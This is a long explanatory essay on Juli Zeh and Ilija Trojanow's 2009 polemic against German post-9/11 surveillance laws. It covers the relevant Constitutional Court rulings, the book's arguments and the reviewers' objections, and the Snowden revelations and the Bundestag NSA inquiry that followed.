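# Juli Zeh and Ilija Trojanow's "Angriff auf die Freiheit" (2009): its arguments, its reception and how its warnings held up

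## German security laws after 2001 and the two authors

*Angriff auf die Freiheit* ("Attack on Freedom") is a polemic by the novelists Juli Zeh and Ilija Trojanow against the security laws that Germany passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its subtitle translates as "security madness, the surveillance state and the dismantling of civil rights". The Munich publisher Carl Hanser released it in August 2009, a few weeks before the federal election of 27 September. The book has 176 pages, with eleven chapters and an appendix. At the Berlin launch, Zeh and Trojanow said that they had written every passage together, according to *The threat of security* (2009), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW. Trojanow named eighteenth-century political pamphlets, including Jonathan Swift's, as a model.

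Readers in 2009 had seen eight years of news coverage of these laws, but a reader today needs to know what the laws allowed and which constitutional limits already applied to them.

### The census ruling of 1983

The right at the centre of the dispute emerged from a conflict over the Census Act of 1982, which required everyone in West Germany to state, among much else, their religious affiliation, main source of income, employer and how they travelled to work. Officials could compare some of the answers with the civil registers to correct them, and could pass individual records, without names, to other authorities. Opponents called for a boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down laws and hear complaints from individuals, suspended the census by interim order on 13 April 1983 (Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik, 2024).

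In its final decision, the *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the general right of personality. Under this right, each person may in principle decide who collects and uses their personal data. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest if a clear and proportionate statute permits it. To be proportionate, a measure must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for it, and not restrict rights more than that aim justifies. The judges found little wrong with the census questions themselves and let them stand, but they ordered extra safeguards for the count and voided the comparison with the registers and most of the transfers to other authorities.

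Ron Steinke (2012), writing in the legal journal *Forum Recht*, pointed out a weakness in this protection. Since 1983 German authorities have needed a statute to gather data, but once parliament has passed one, the collection is usually lawful. This helps to explain why German arguments about surveillance are so often about the wording of particular paragraphs, and why so many of them end up before the Constitutional Court.

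### From concrete danger to precaution

Traditionally, German authorities needed a reason specific to the person or the situation before they could intrude on anyone. The police could step in against a concrete danger (*konkrete Gefahr*), meaning that specific facts made harm likely, and they acted primarily against whoever was causing it. Prosecutors could investigate once facts pointed to a crime. Preventive surveillance, which means watching people to stop crimes not yet committed, loosens both requirements.

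After the attacks of September 2001, some of whose perpetrators had lived in Germany, the German police ran a dragnet search (*Rasterfahndung*) for "sleepers", terrorists who live quietly until somebody activates them. Because sleepers do nothing conspicuous, the police searched by personal characteristics instead of behaviour. They looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from a list of mainly Muslim countries. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous federal state, a court compelled universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners to hand over about 5.2 million records, which yielded 11,004 matches. Nationwide, almost 32,000 records went to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) for a database of possible sleepers.

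These figures appear in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006*, on a complaint by a Moroccan student at Duisburg University. By then, four and a half years on, the search had not exposed a single sleeper. The judges still accepted much of the government's case. They ranked the security of the population equally with other high constitutional values, upheld the police statute, and conceded that parliament may readjust the balance between freedom and security as threats change. But they objected to how the lower courts had applied the statute. They held that a general threat, "such as the persistent threat of terrorism since the 9/11 attacks", does not justify a dragnet. The police need facts that point to a specific danger, for instance that somebody is preparing an attack.

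In the order, the judges also explained how police searches of records can harm people who have done nothing. Such a search raises their chance of being investigated further, and when the criteria are religion and origin, it can stigmatise a whole group. People who feel watched may also stop using their rights, which the judges counted as damage to democracy as well as to the individual. Critics of the security laws called the problem *Generalverdacht*, or general suspicion, meaning the treatment of the whole population as possible offenders.

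### The laws in force in 2009

Otto Schily, a Social Democrat and interior minister from 1998 to 2005, introduced the first measures. His first anti-terror package, in the autumn of 2001, made it possible to ban religious associations and led to a new offence of supporting terrorist organisations abroad. The second, in force from January 2002, changed many existing laws and was so thick that the press called it the "Otto catalogue", after a mail-order company. It gave the domestic intelligence service the power to ask banks, airlines, postal companies and telephone companies about their customers, and opened the way for biometric features in passports and identity cards. Parliament limited the main intelligence powers to five years, but extended and widened them in 2007.

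Germany introduced the biometric passport in two steps under a 2004 European regulation. From November 2005, new passports carried a chip with a digital photograph. From November 2007, the chip also held two fingerprints, normally from the index fingers. The law did not create a central fingerprint database, and the passport office had to delete its own copy once the holder had collected the passport. Opponents were troubled that every citizen who wanted to travel outside Europe had to give fingerprints, a procedure people knew from the police station.

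Data retention (*Vorratsdatenspeicherung*) went further, legally requiring telecom companies to store everyone's connection data for a set period, even if they were not suspected of anything. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the law on 9 November 2007 and it took effect on 1 January 2008, according to *German Federal Constitutional Court rejects data retention law* (2010), an article by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups.

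The Federal Constitutional Court's *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional* (2010), a press release on its ruling seven months after the book, describes how data retention worked. Companies had to keep records of practically every call, text message, fax, email and internet connection for six months, showing who communicated with whom, for how long and from where. They did not store the content or the addresses of the websites that people visited. After the six months, they had one more month to delete everything. Investigators needed a judge's decision to see the records, but parliament drew up no closed list of crimes for which they could request them. Any offence committed by phone or internet could qualify if the request seemed proportionate in the individual case. The authorities could identify the customer behind a known internet address without a judge's decision, even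 for an administrative offence.

The government could again cite EU law. A 2006 directive required every member state to order data retention for at least six months and at most two years, and Germany chose the minimum. The directive was about prosecuting serious crime, but the German law also provided for use of the data by the police to avert dangers and by the intelligence services.

### Wolfgang Schäuble and the new BKA

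Schily's successor, the Christian Democrat Wolfgang Schäuble, was interior minister when the book appeared. The surveillance measure most closely linked with him is the online search (*Online-Durchsuchung*), in which the authorities secretly access the contents of a person's computer over the internet. Investigators exploit a security hole or plant spyware, and can then read the hard disk, follow what the user is doing and even control the machine remotely.

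For some time, covert online searches had no proper legal basis. Under Schily, the ministry had considered an internal instruction sufficient for searches by the intelligence service. On 31 January 2007 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for criminal cases, decided that the code of criminal procedure did not cover such searches either (Deiters and Albrecht 2008). North Rhine-Westphalia had meanwhile passed the first German law explicitly allowing an intelligence office to carry them out, and this law reached the Constitutional Court.

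The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* declared that power void. The judges found that existing rights, including informational self-determination, did not fully protect people when somebody breaks into a whole computer, because it holds so much of a person's life at once. They therefore established a new fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. The state may still carry out online searches if facts indicate a specific danger to life, limb, liberty or the foundations of the state, and if the law protects the core of private life. In principle, a judge must order the search first.

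Schäuble took this as instructions. EDRi's *Germany: New basic right to privacy of computer systems* reported that he expected the coalition to agree soon on a bill allowing the BKA to conduct online searches, while privacy advocates noted that the bill would now have to stay within a narrow definition of terrorist danger. The ministry had already tried to calm the public with a list of questions and answers. *Neuerliche Nachhilfestunden in Karlsruhe*, by the civil-liberties association Humanistische Union, records that officials promised in this list that online searches would not be used to monitor law-abiding citizens.

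The resulting BKA law dates from 25 December 2008 and took effect a week later. Until then the BKA had investigated crimes and left prevention to the police forces of the *Länder*, as DW's *Anti-terror laws partially unconstitutional* explains. Now it could act itself to avert dangers from international terrorism, a task for which parliament had amended the constitution in 2006. According to the facts section of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016*, BKA officers could secretly record conversations and take pictures outside the home, attach tracking devices, use informants and undercover investigators, bug and film inside homes, run dragnet searches, tap telephones, obtain connection data and search computers online. Most of these methods already existed somewhere in German law, but the new law concentrated them in one federal police force, for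 use before any crime had taken place.

Other proposals by Schäuble never became law. He wanted the armed forces to be able to act inside Germany, and in a July 2007 interview with *Der Spiegel* he raised the idea of banning people the police considered dangerous from using mobile phones and the internet. The interview also touched on the legal status of targeted killings. These remarks shaped his public image at least as much as the statutes did.

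### What the Constitutional Court had already stopped

By August 2009 the Court had cut back these measures:

- Air security, 15 February 2006: the press release Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) records the end of a power to shoot down hijacked airliners.
- Dragnet searches, 4 April 2006: the Federal Constitutional Court restricted them to cases of specific danger.
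- Online searches, 27 February 2008: the Federal Constitutional Court voided the North Rhine-Westphalian law.
- Number plate scanning, 11 March 2008: police laws in two *Länder* fell, as the title of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008) states.
- Data retention, March and November 2008: interim orders of the Federal Constitutional Court limited the transfer of stored data to the authorities until the final ruling.

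Only the first of these rulings set a limit that lawmakers could not avoid by redrafting the law. The judges held that a state that shoots down a plane with innocent people on board uses their deaths as a means to save others, which violates human dignity. For dragnets and online searches, they set out the conditions under which the police could use them, and the BKA law then included both powers.

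Schäuble's view of such limits became notorious among critics. FIfF (2008), the journal of an association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, quoted the minister as saying that the red line is "always defined by the constitution, which one can, however, change". The journal commented that a line anyone can move is worth nothing. Schäuble was right about most of the constitution, which parliament can amend with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but his statement did little to reassure people who were relying on the Court.

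### The protest movement

The book was part of a protest movement that had been growing for three years. On 20 October 2006, about 250 people marched in Bielefeld under the slogan *Freiheit statt Angst* ("Freedom, not fear"). In September 2007, while the data retention bill was before parliament, some 15,000 marched in Berlin. The data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein called it the largest protest for data protection in twenty years, that is, since the census boycott. The biggest march, with about 25,000 people, took place in Berlin on 12 September 2009, a month after the book came out and two weeks before the election.

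From 2007 on, the organiser was the Arbeitskreis Vorratsdatenspeicherung (AK Vorrat), a working group against data retention. It also started the mass complaint against the retention law. Some 35,000 citizens, by the EDRi article's count, brought that complaint to the Constitutional Court on 31 December 2007.

Bloggers gave the movement its best-known slogan, "Stasi 2.0", which combined the name of East Germany's secret police with the version number in "Web 2.0" and targeted Schäuble personally. A T-shirt printer in Leipzig at first refused the campaign's motif as libellous but later printed it.

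The activists disagreed about how much they had won in court. Some called the online search ruling a Pyrrhic victory because it permitted such searches in principle. Bettina Winsemann, who blogged as Twister, rejected that view as too simple in *3:0 für die Bürgerrechte* ("3–0 for civil rights") and praised the decision as wise. She was not neutral, having been one of the complainants in the case, and Steinke quotes her as saying of the new fundamental right, "That's my baby!"

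### The two authors

Juli Zeh, a lawyer and novelist from Bonn, studied law in Passau and Leipzig, published a first novel in 2001 and in 2003 passed the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers to practise. In early 2008 Zeh lodged a constitutional complaint against the fingerprints in the new passports. Zeh's novel *Corpus Delicti* (in English *The Method*) appeared in 2009, some months before *Angriff auf die Freiheit*. It is set in the mid-twenty-first century, in a state that has made health the first duty of its citizens and checks their sleep, diet and exercise. The heroine, a biologist, believes in this system until it destroys her brother. Many readers of the polemic therefore already knew Zeh's view of surveillance from the novel.

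Trojanow's connection with the subject is biographical. He was born in Sofia in 1965, under communist rule. His family fled in 1971 and received asylum in West Germany, and he spent much of his childhood in Kenya. German readers knew him best for *Der Weltensammler* (*The Collector of Worlds*, 2006), a novel about the British explorer Richard Burton, but he had also written reportage on Bulgaria and on how the old communist elite there kept its influence after 1989.

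## The book's arguments and the reviewers' objections

Zeh and Trojanow wrote for the general reader, using accident statistics, thought experiments and references to George Orwell's *1984*. Zeh had already made parts of their argument in a 2008 interview, and both authors returned to it later. In 2015 *German Studies Review* printed an English excerpt from the book, translated by Josh Alvizu and Marc Petersdorff.

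### A small risk and a large reaction

About 5,000 Germans die on the roads each year and 15,000 die of flu, and the hot summer of 2003 killed roughly 9,000, according to figures DW took from the book. Zeh and Trojanow said that people accept these dangers because they know nobody can guarantee absolute safety. Terrorism provokes a far stronger response, although it kills far fewer people, because terrorists, unlike viruses, want people to be afraid, they argued. "The core of terrorism is the message of fear it sends," Zeh said at the launch, and it works only when many people take that message to heart. A government that responds with ever stricter laws therefore amplifies the message. Trojanow went further and called society's reaction the only real danger that terrorism poses.

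The death toll in Germany was even lower than this comparison suggests. Islamist terrorists killed nobody in the country between September 2001 and August 2009. Two men left suitcase bombs on regional trains in 2006, but the bombs failed to explode. The Red Army Faction (RAF), the left-wing group whose attacks prompted the security laws of the 1970s, killed more than thirty people in over two decades. In 2011, after the book appeared, the public learned that a neo-Nazi cell, the NSU, had murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, still little more than one a year. The police had not recognised the killings as terrorism.

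But a low toll may be due to good police work. *Der Überwachungsstaat* (2008), an essay in the civil-liberties journal *vorgänge*, raised this objection some months before the book appeared, against critics who had compared terrorism with bee stings and accidents in the bath. By the essay's count, the authorities had discovered and stopped seven of nine attacks prepared in Germany, missing only the attackers of 11 September and the suitcase bombers. The RAF had mostly attacked senior officials and business leaders, whereas Islamists chose trains, restaurants and festivals, which the police can hardly protect. The police also have to act early against a suicide bomber, who needs no escape route.

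This is a good reason for some preventive policing, but it does little to justify the particular laws that Zeh and Trojanow attacked. The essay dates from late 2008, before the BKA's new powers took effect, so those powers cannot have stopped any of the seven plots. Data retention had been running for less than a year.

A second objection is that averages mislead when a single attack can kill thousands. But if an attack as deadly as that of 11 September, which killed nearly 3,000 people, struck Germany once every ten years, it would add 300 deaths a year, about a seventeenth of the road toll. The premise that terrorism is a small risk to the individual therefore holds despite both objections. It is harder to settle whether the state overreacted, because people do not judge murder by numbers alone. The *vorgänge* essay mentions a proposal to give up counter-terrorism and compensate the victims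 with the money saved, and dismisses it as cynical and politically hopeless. Zeh and Trojanow did not deny that terrorism is dangerous. But to prove that the state overreacted, they would have had to show how much each law restricted liberty and how much safety it added, which mortality figures cannot establish.

### The state as the greater danger

Zeh and Trojanow also argue that surveillance merely shifts the danger from terrorists to the state. States have historically done far more harm than terrorists, and surveillance gives the state more power over its citizens. Using it against terrorism therefore increases the greater threat, which is the state itself.

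Zeh explained the mechanism in *Volkszählung „Zensus 2011“* (2011), an interview with a Berlin law journal about that year's census. She hoped that the danger of a new dictatorship was only abstract for the moment, but the records will still exist if one ever arises. She cited East Germany as proof that collecting data serves a dictatorship well. Linking records increases the danger, because anyone who can combine a person's entry in the residents' register with their health insurance and tax files, she said, knows practically everything about them.

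The *vorgänge* essay treats police methods as neutral tools. A camera pointed at a synagogue is a threat in an antisemitic state but a welcome protection in one that wants to keep its Jewish citizens safe. The essay argues that dictatorships do not need advanced technology and that the technology does not make them more likely. It adds that earlier fears had largely not come true. The emergency laws that students fought in the late 1960s had been irrelevant in practice for decades, and officials had apparently used the census data of the 1980s only for statistics.

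Zeh worried about what a dictatorship would inherit, which is a separate question from the one discussed so far, whether surveillance brings a dictatorship about. A new regime would have found less than she feared, because the law required connection data and fingerprints to be deleted. Her argument applies better to permanent registers. However, a regime that can rewrite the law can also abolish the deletion periods.

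### Suspicion of everyone

In *Zur Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Einführung biometrischer Merkmale in Reisepässe* (2008), an interview about her constitutional complaint, Zeh argued that fingerprinting everybody who wants a passport puts them all under general suspicion, because the police take fingerprints from people they suspect of crimes. She added that no politician had been able to tell her what the prints were for. She said that the old passports had caused no problems with forgery, that no country outside the EU demanded the new ones, and that suicide attackers do not care whether anyone can identify them. She predicted that within a few years a database would hold the fingerprints of all citizens across Europe, unless political resistance formed. In the book, as DW reported, Zeh and Trojanow went further and claimed that the government wanted to know about law-abiding citizens at least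 as much as it wanted to find troublemakers.

*Der Überwachungsstaat* replies to the book on data retention. It argues that the duty to store data affected everybody but left the presumption of innocence intact, because the police could look at the records only when they had a specific suspicion, and nobody searched them for guilt among unsuspected people. It adds that the police had already been using phone companies' billing records thousands of times a year, and that civil-liberties groups had shown no interest. It says the changes were that customers could no longer object to the storage, companies kept the data twice as long, and the records covered more, such as incoming calls.

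Even so, the essay concluded that data retention was probably disproportionate and unconstitutional, because large stores of data invite theft and misuse. This objection to the law does not depend on accepting the talk of general suspicion.

The phrase, a slogan about "all citizens", also tends to hide that surveillance does not affect everyone equally. The *vorgänge* essay predicted that it would hit marginalised minorities hardest. Zeh's own best example, from the 2011 interview, supports this: country of birth plus age, sex, religion and regular visits to a particular mosque can be enough to put someone on a blacklist. The police had used a similar list of traits in the dragnet after 2001, which cast suspicion on young Muslim men.

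### "Nothing to hide"

Supporters of the security laws often said that people with nothing to hide had nothing to fear. Zeh replied in the 2008 interview that institutions with power over individuals, rather than individuals themselves, decide who has something to hide. Those institutions can change their criteria, and the people affected may never learn what they are, so having a clear conscience now does not protect anyone later. At the launch, according to DW, Trojanow defended privacy itself, arguing that somebody without any secrets is no longer free, even if the state never uses what it knows.

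A defender of the laws can reply that in a democracy parliament decides in public what is criminal, and courts check how officials apply the law. The *vorgänge* essay comes close to this position. It argues that what a state forbids matters more than how the police investigate. In its view, a state that punishes political opinions or homosexuality is repressive even if it relies on informers and house searches, and civil-liberties groups should fight bad criminal laws before they turn to police equipment.

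That reply works for offences, which anyone can look up, but less well for profiles, which the authorities draw up and do not publish. A person can fit one, and so have something to hide, without knowing it. Zeh said in 2011 that innocent people had ended up in custody because their data matched a profile.

### The intruder at the desk

In one passage, as DW summarised it, Zeh and Trojanow ask readers to imagine coming home and finding a stranger going through their computer. Almost everyone would be outraged, yet most people do not mind if an investigator far away reads the same hard disk over the internet. Zeh and Trojanow argue that the two intrusions differ only in how visible they are, so people should object to both.

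The comparison relies on how much a computer contains. *Die "Online-Durchsuchung" und die Angst vor dem Überwachungsstaat* (2008), another *vorgänge* article, describes the PC as a notebook, archive and diary in one, and its owner as "naked" before the secret observer.

In *Security versus freedom*, a 2015 essay, Trojanow described how the Bulgarian secret service planted microphones in his family's flat in Sofia when he was a child, to collect evidence against his uncle. The operation took 24 employees. They had the uncle's boss send him on a business trip, summoned Trojanow's aunt and grandmother to the interior ministry, and invited a pensioner in the building to a club where an agent could watch her. Trojanow wrote that a few keyboard commands would do the same job today, but that the old story still shocks people more because digital surveillance leaves no physical trace. The story also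 shows a limit on surveillance that the thought experiment misses, since the state could bug only so many flats when a single one required two dozen people.

The intruder is a poor legal analogy, because a stranger at the desk is a burglar, whereas German investigators needed a judge's order for an online search. A house search with a warrant, which most people accept, is a closer comparison. According to *Der Überwachungssstaat*, investigators took away laptops or copied hard disks in tens of thousands of house searches, whereas online searches were technically difficult and likely to remain rare. The essay suggests that if parliament had introduced the house search in the same year as the BKA law, the protest movement would probably have fought that instead. Secrecy still counts in the book's favour, because people whose laptops the police take know about it and can go to court at once,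 while the target of a secret search cannot.

Zeh and Trojanow extended the point to companies. Trojanow admitted to DW that he still used his Google email account although he knew that the company stored his data. By 2011 Zeh was distinguishing more sharply between the state and companies. She argued that the state seriously restricts a basic right when it forces people to hand over data, but she saw mainly a problem of consumer protection, comparable to the list of ingredients on a food packet, when people give data to a company voluntarily. She thought strict state-imposed data protection on the internet neither desirable nor feasible, and trusted that people would eventually learn what their data was worth. Her later position weakens the parallel between the investigator and the company.

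### Is Germany a democracy?

The book's most sweeping claim is that Germans do not live in a democracy. In interviews, Zeh gave some reasoning that might support it. In 2008 she said that ministers who could not get a measure through the national parliament could try again in Brussels, where members of governments negotiate among themselves. She called the passport law the best example. In 2011 she added that citizens had stopped believing their political opinions mattered, because politicians kept telling them that practical constraints, Europe or the economy left no choice.

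These are real complaints about how a democracy works, but they do not show that Germany had stopped being one. The book came out weeks before a free election. The *vorgänge* essay points out that the Free Democrats, the Left, the Greens and often the Social Democrats opposed Schäuble's course, and that even the Christian Democratic president, Horst Köhler, had criticised the stream of new proposals. Zeh herself had said in 2008 that data protection concerned the core of "our democracy". The claim is more persuasive as a warning about where the country was heading than as a description of Germany in 2009.

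### What the reviewers objected to

Gerrit Bartels reviewed the book in the Berlin daily *Tagesspiegel* on 13 August 2009, Mirko Smiljanic on the radio station Deutschlandfunk on 17 August, Peter Stuetzle for DW on 25 August and Milos Vec in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 15 September. Their objections included that the book said little new, was crude in form, offered no remedies and overlooked the courts.

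The complaint about novelty is hard to dispute. *Vom Rechtsstaat zur Sicherheitsgesellschaft* (2007) cites a 2002 warning by Winfried Hassemer, a former constitutional judge, that Germany was moving towards security at the expense of freedom. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Der Staat als Herrschaftsmaschine* (2007) had already called for resistance to Schäuble's plans, which it described as turning the Federal Republic into a surveillance state. But Zeh's hopes for the book did not depend on originality, and two well-known novelists could reach readers who did not follow legal journals. She told DW that climate change, too, had begun as a topic for "a small minority of freaks" before it became a major issue worldwide, and that she wished the same for data protection.

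Trojanow defended the book's polemical form by citing Swift's pamphlets, in which, he said, Swift used language and good arguments to make a problem visible. Zeh was generally sympathetic to overstatement. Richter (2016) notes in a doctoral thesis on her work that Zeh, in later lectures on writing, named exaggeration and ambiguity as the two pillars of literature. Exaggeration served her well in her novel *Corpus Delicti*, which DW praised as a compelling warning. A polemic about existing statutes is different, because readers can check it against the statutes. Zeh and Trojanow also wanted readers to believe them, whereas Swift, in his most famous pamphlet, relied on readers not to take literally his proposal that the Irish poor sell their children as food.

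Trojanow accepted that the book contained no solutions. He said a pamphlet should show people the problem and get them to do something about it. Zeh was more specific elsewhere, suggesting a census with fewer questions, voluntary answers and code numbers in place of names.

The objection about the courts is the most serious. Stuetzle pointed out in his DW review that not every proposal becomes law, that German courts often stop those that violate civil liberties, and that this may be why most Germans, according to surveys, did not feel threatened by their government. The polling was less clear than that, since 54% of respondents in a 2007 survey for the magazine *Stern*, cited in the *vorgänge* essay, feared that Schäuble was creating a surveillance state. But Stuetzle was right about the courts, and Zeh did not deny it in 2011, when she said it pained her to see the Constitutional Court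 intervene again and again to cut politicians' eagerness back to a tolerable level. She argued that under a proper separation of powers, lawmakers would restrain themselves and the Court would not have to act as a kind of political authority. Her reply is strong, since a complaint takes years and the state can use a power in the meantime. It is also a milder charge than the book's, because a country whose highest court keeps overruling the government still has working safeguards.

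### Who spreads the fear?

*Der Überwachungssstaat* directed its main argument at the protest movement as a whole. It argued that most Germans had never knowingly experienced secret surveillance, so their beliefs about it came from public debate, and therefore partly from critics of surveillance. If those critics exaggerate, they produce some of the intimidation that they blame on the state. The essay cited a lawyer for AK Vorrat, the group behind the mass complaint, who told the Constitutional Court that a single patient who avoided phoning a doctor for fear of data retention could die as a result. The essay replied that everyone in the debate shared responsibility for such fears. It recommended mockery and better music to mobilise people.

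This is awkward for Zeh and Trojanow, who accused politicians of increasing the fear of terrorism by talking about it. Their own warnings may have the same effect on the fear of surveillance. But the essay did not blame anyone for warning of real dangers, so the objection depends on how far its own warnings were exaggerated. By 2015 Trojanow considered that question closed. He recalled that people had often accused him and Zeh of exaggeration and hysteria, and wrote that after Edward Snowden's disclosures nobody disputed the existence of mass surveillance any more.

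### Can freedom and security be balanced?

In the same essay Trojanow attacked the idea, shared by nearly all sides, that a society must balance freedom and security. He argued that freedom belongs to the individual from birth. Security is one of a society's many goals, and nobody can ever fully reach it, so there is always a reason to demand more. He therefore called limiting freedom for the sake of security "conceptual nonsense" and said it would be more honest to speak of surveillance and fear. He also complained that nobody checks whether the new measures work, and that the security sector need only claim to have foiled an attack, while supermarket food has to carry nutritional information.

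Trojanow is right that a goal without an end point makes a bad counterweight. But German courts test whether a particular measure is proportionate, rather than weighing freedom against security in general. Zeh, the lawyer of the two, used this kind of weighing, which her co-author rejected, when she discussed the census. She argued that to draw constituency boundaries the state needs to know who people are and where they live, but not whether they have an indoor toilet.

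*Der Überwachungsstaat* offers a more practical way to act on Trojanow's doubts. It accepts proportionality as a restraint on the police, but notes that it leaves ordinary people feeling that the state can listen in anywhere. The essay therefore proposes amending the constitution to put conversations at home and handwritten diaries beyond the reach of every authority, without exception. The police would lose little, since they had been bugging homes about thirty times a year, and did so only six times in the year after a restrictive Constitutional Court ruling in 2004.

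## What the Snowden disclosures confirmed and what they did not

Trojanow's view that Edward Snowden had settled the argument over whether the warnings were exaggerated is only partly right. Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret documents, and newspapers began publishing stories from it in June 2013. The documents proved that governments collected communications on an enormous scale. But they mostly concerned American and British agencies, whereas Zeh and Trojanow had attacked German laws, and they did not prove that the surveillance programmes caused all the harm their critics feared.

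### What the documents showed

The first story, on 5 June 2013, revealed a secret court order requiring the US telephone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' connection data every day. The agency collected such records in bulk, without suspecting the people concerned of anything. German data retention had been milder in that the companies kept the records and investigators needed a judge's decision to see them.

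PRISM, which became public a day later, also covered content. The NSA used it to obtain emails, chats and stored files from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Early reports said the agency had direct access to the companies' servers, which the companies denied. Official accounts published later describe a narrower procedure. The NSA selects a foreigner outside the United States, the government sends the company an identifier such as an email address, and the company must hand over that account's communications. A secret court approves the general rules each year, but not the individual targets. The US government counted about 89,000 targets in 2013. The NSA also received the messages other people sent to these targets, but PRISM did not cover the whole population.

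Tempora came closer to that. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables that carry international phone and internet traffic. It could store the content for three days and the connection data for thirty, so analysts could search both later. An ordinary email from Germany could be stored just because it passed through Britain.

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time, showed how far the agencies wanted to go when he asked why the NSA could not collect all the data, all the time. Albert Klütsch quotes the remark in the Humanistische Union's *Rezensionen zum Schwerpunkt „Überwachung“*, a set of book reviews from 2014.

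### The German government's defence

The first articles appeared in the middle of the Bundestag election campaign, as Roth notes in *Wer kontrolliert wen?* (2016). In July the interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, called security a "super fundamental right", although the Constitutional Court had ranked it equally with other high constitutional values in 2006. On 12 August Ronald Pofalla, who ran the Chancellery, announced that the NSA and GCHQ had assured Germany in writing that they obeyed German law on German soil. He added that the Americans had offered an agreement not to spy on Germany, and declared the accusation of total surveillance dealt with.

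The offer became a scandal of its own, and the opposition parties later called it a campaign lie. By their account, the Americans had proposed only a working group, and the White House insisted that it had ruled out a "no-spy" agreement from the start. Nina Warken, a Christian Democrat, replied in parliament that intensive negotiations had taken place in the summer of 2013, and cited testimony by Frank-Walter Steinmeier, a former foreign minister, that these had been real. Both accounts can be true, because a government can negotiate for something that the other side has never offered, but voters had heard that there was an offer.

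### The writers' protest

Zeh published an open letter to Chancellor Angela Merkel on 25 July 2013, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and as an online petition. Trojanow signed it, as did the novelists Ingo Schulze, Sten Nadolny and Feridun Zaimoglu. In the letter, which Richter analyses in the thesis on Zeh, she complained that people could not control how much data the agencies collected and did not know what happened to it. She asked Merkel whether the government wanted the NSA to monitor Germans in ways that the constitution forbids to German authorities, and whether the government was circumventing the rule of law instead of defending it.

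On 18 September, four days before the election, a little over twenty writers carried the petition to the Chancellery in cardboard boxes. The boxes were marked with the number of signatures, 67,407, and the slogan "No, you can't", a reversal of Barack Obama's campaign slogan. A security fence kept the writers off the grounds, and television footage shows one of them trying to lift a box over it. National news programmes covered the march, which is unusual for such a small demonstration. According to Richter, Merkel had still not answered the letter by 2016.

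Two weeks later, on 30 September 2013, airline staff in Salvador da Bahia, Brazil, refused to let Trojanow board a flight to the United States, where he was due to attend the German Studies Association's conference in Denver. The association's journal later printed the excerpt from the book. The staff referred to US border security but gave no reason. Many commentators suspected a connection with his criticism of the NSA, which is possible but unproven.

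Zeh, Trojanow and several colleagues then sought support abroad. In an appeal of 10 December 2013, they called mass surveillance theft and demanded a binding international convention on digital rights. More than 500 writers from around the world signed the appeal, including five Nobel laureates, and about thirty newspapers printed it. Eight days later the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on privacy in the digital age. The appeal can hardly have caused this, since Brazil and Germany had introduced the text in November. The resolution is not binding, and the convention the writers wanted never came about.

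These responses are relevant to the book's complaint that people do not care about surveillance they cannot see. The petition drew almost twice as many supporters as the mass complaint against data retention, although an online signature takes less effort. Merkel's party nevertheless won the election with 41.5% of the vote. Voters may have objected to surveillance and still cared more about the economy, so the result does not prove indifference.

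The reaction in October 2013 to the news that the NSA had targeted Merkel's mobile phone is better evidence for Zeh and Trojanow. Her government had treated the matter as closed until then, but Merkel now protested that spying among friends was unacceptable. Werner Koep-Kerstin, another of the reviewers for the Humanistische Union, writes that her case made even trusting people doubt that the surveillance was only about terrorism. Zeh and Trojanow had used the stranger at the desk to make a similar point, that people are outraged when they can picture the intrusion.

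In February 2014 the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club and two civil-liberties groups filed a criminal complaint against members of the German government and intelligence officials, and almost 3,000 people joined it. In June the federal prosecutor opened an investigation into the tapping of Merkel's phone, but not into the mass surveillance of everyone else. A year later he closed the investigation for lack of usable evidence.

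### What the Bundestag inquiry found

The Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014. It heard 89 witnesses over 581 hours, worked through 2,401 files and produced a report of 1,822 pages. Patrick Sensburg, the Christian Democrat who chaired it, gave these figures in the closing debate of 28 June 2017, recorded in *Plenarprotokoll 18/242* (2017). About 1,300 pages set out facts that all the parties accepted, though they disagreed about what those facts meant. According to Chase (2017), in *Committee on NSA spying presents final report*, the governing parties published the report alone, after Sensburg refused to release a 450-page dissent by the opposition because he said it contained secrets.

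Sensburg conceded that the NSA inquiry had to some extent become an inquiry into the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The American authorities cooperated to a degree, but the committee could obtain hardly any British documents. The committee did have access to the BND's files and officers, which revealed an operation called Eikonal.

From 2005 to 2008 the BND tapped data in Frankfurt, one of the internet's main hubs, in a joint operation with the NSA. Deutsche Telekom, which carried the traffic, had doubts, and the Chancellery wrote to reassure the company. In a summary of their dissent, *Sondervotum der Fraktionen DIE LINKE. und BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN* (2017), the opposition parties argued that the BND had no legal basis for the tapping because it lacked the orders that German law requires for intercepting protected communications. Filters were supposed to remove Germans' messages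 before anything went to the NSA, but according to the dissent they never did so reliably.

Some of this criticism also came from the government's side. Christian Flisek, who led the Social Democrats on the committee, told the Bundestag that the cooperation with US services had lacked a sufficient legal basis. He mocked the BND's "space theory", the claim that German law did not apply to its interception of satellite signals because the interception took place in space.

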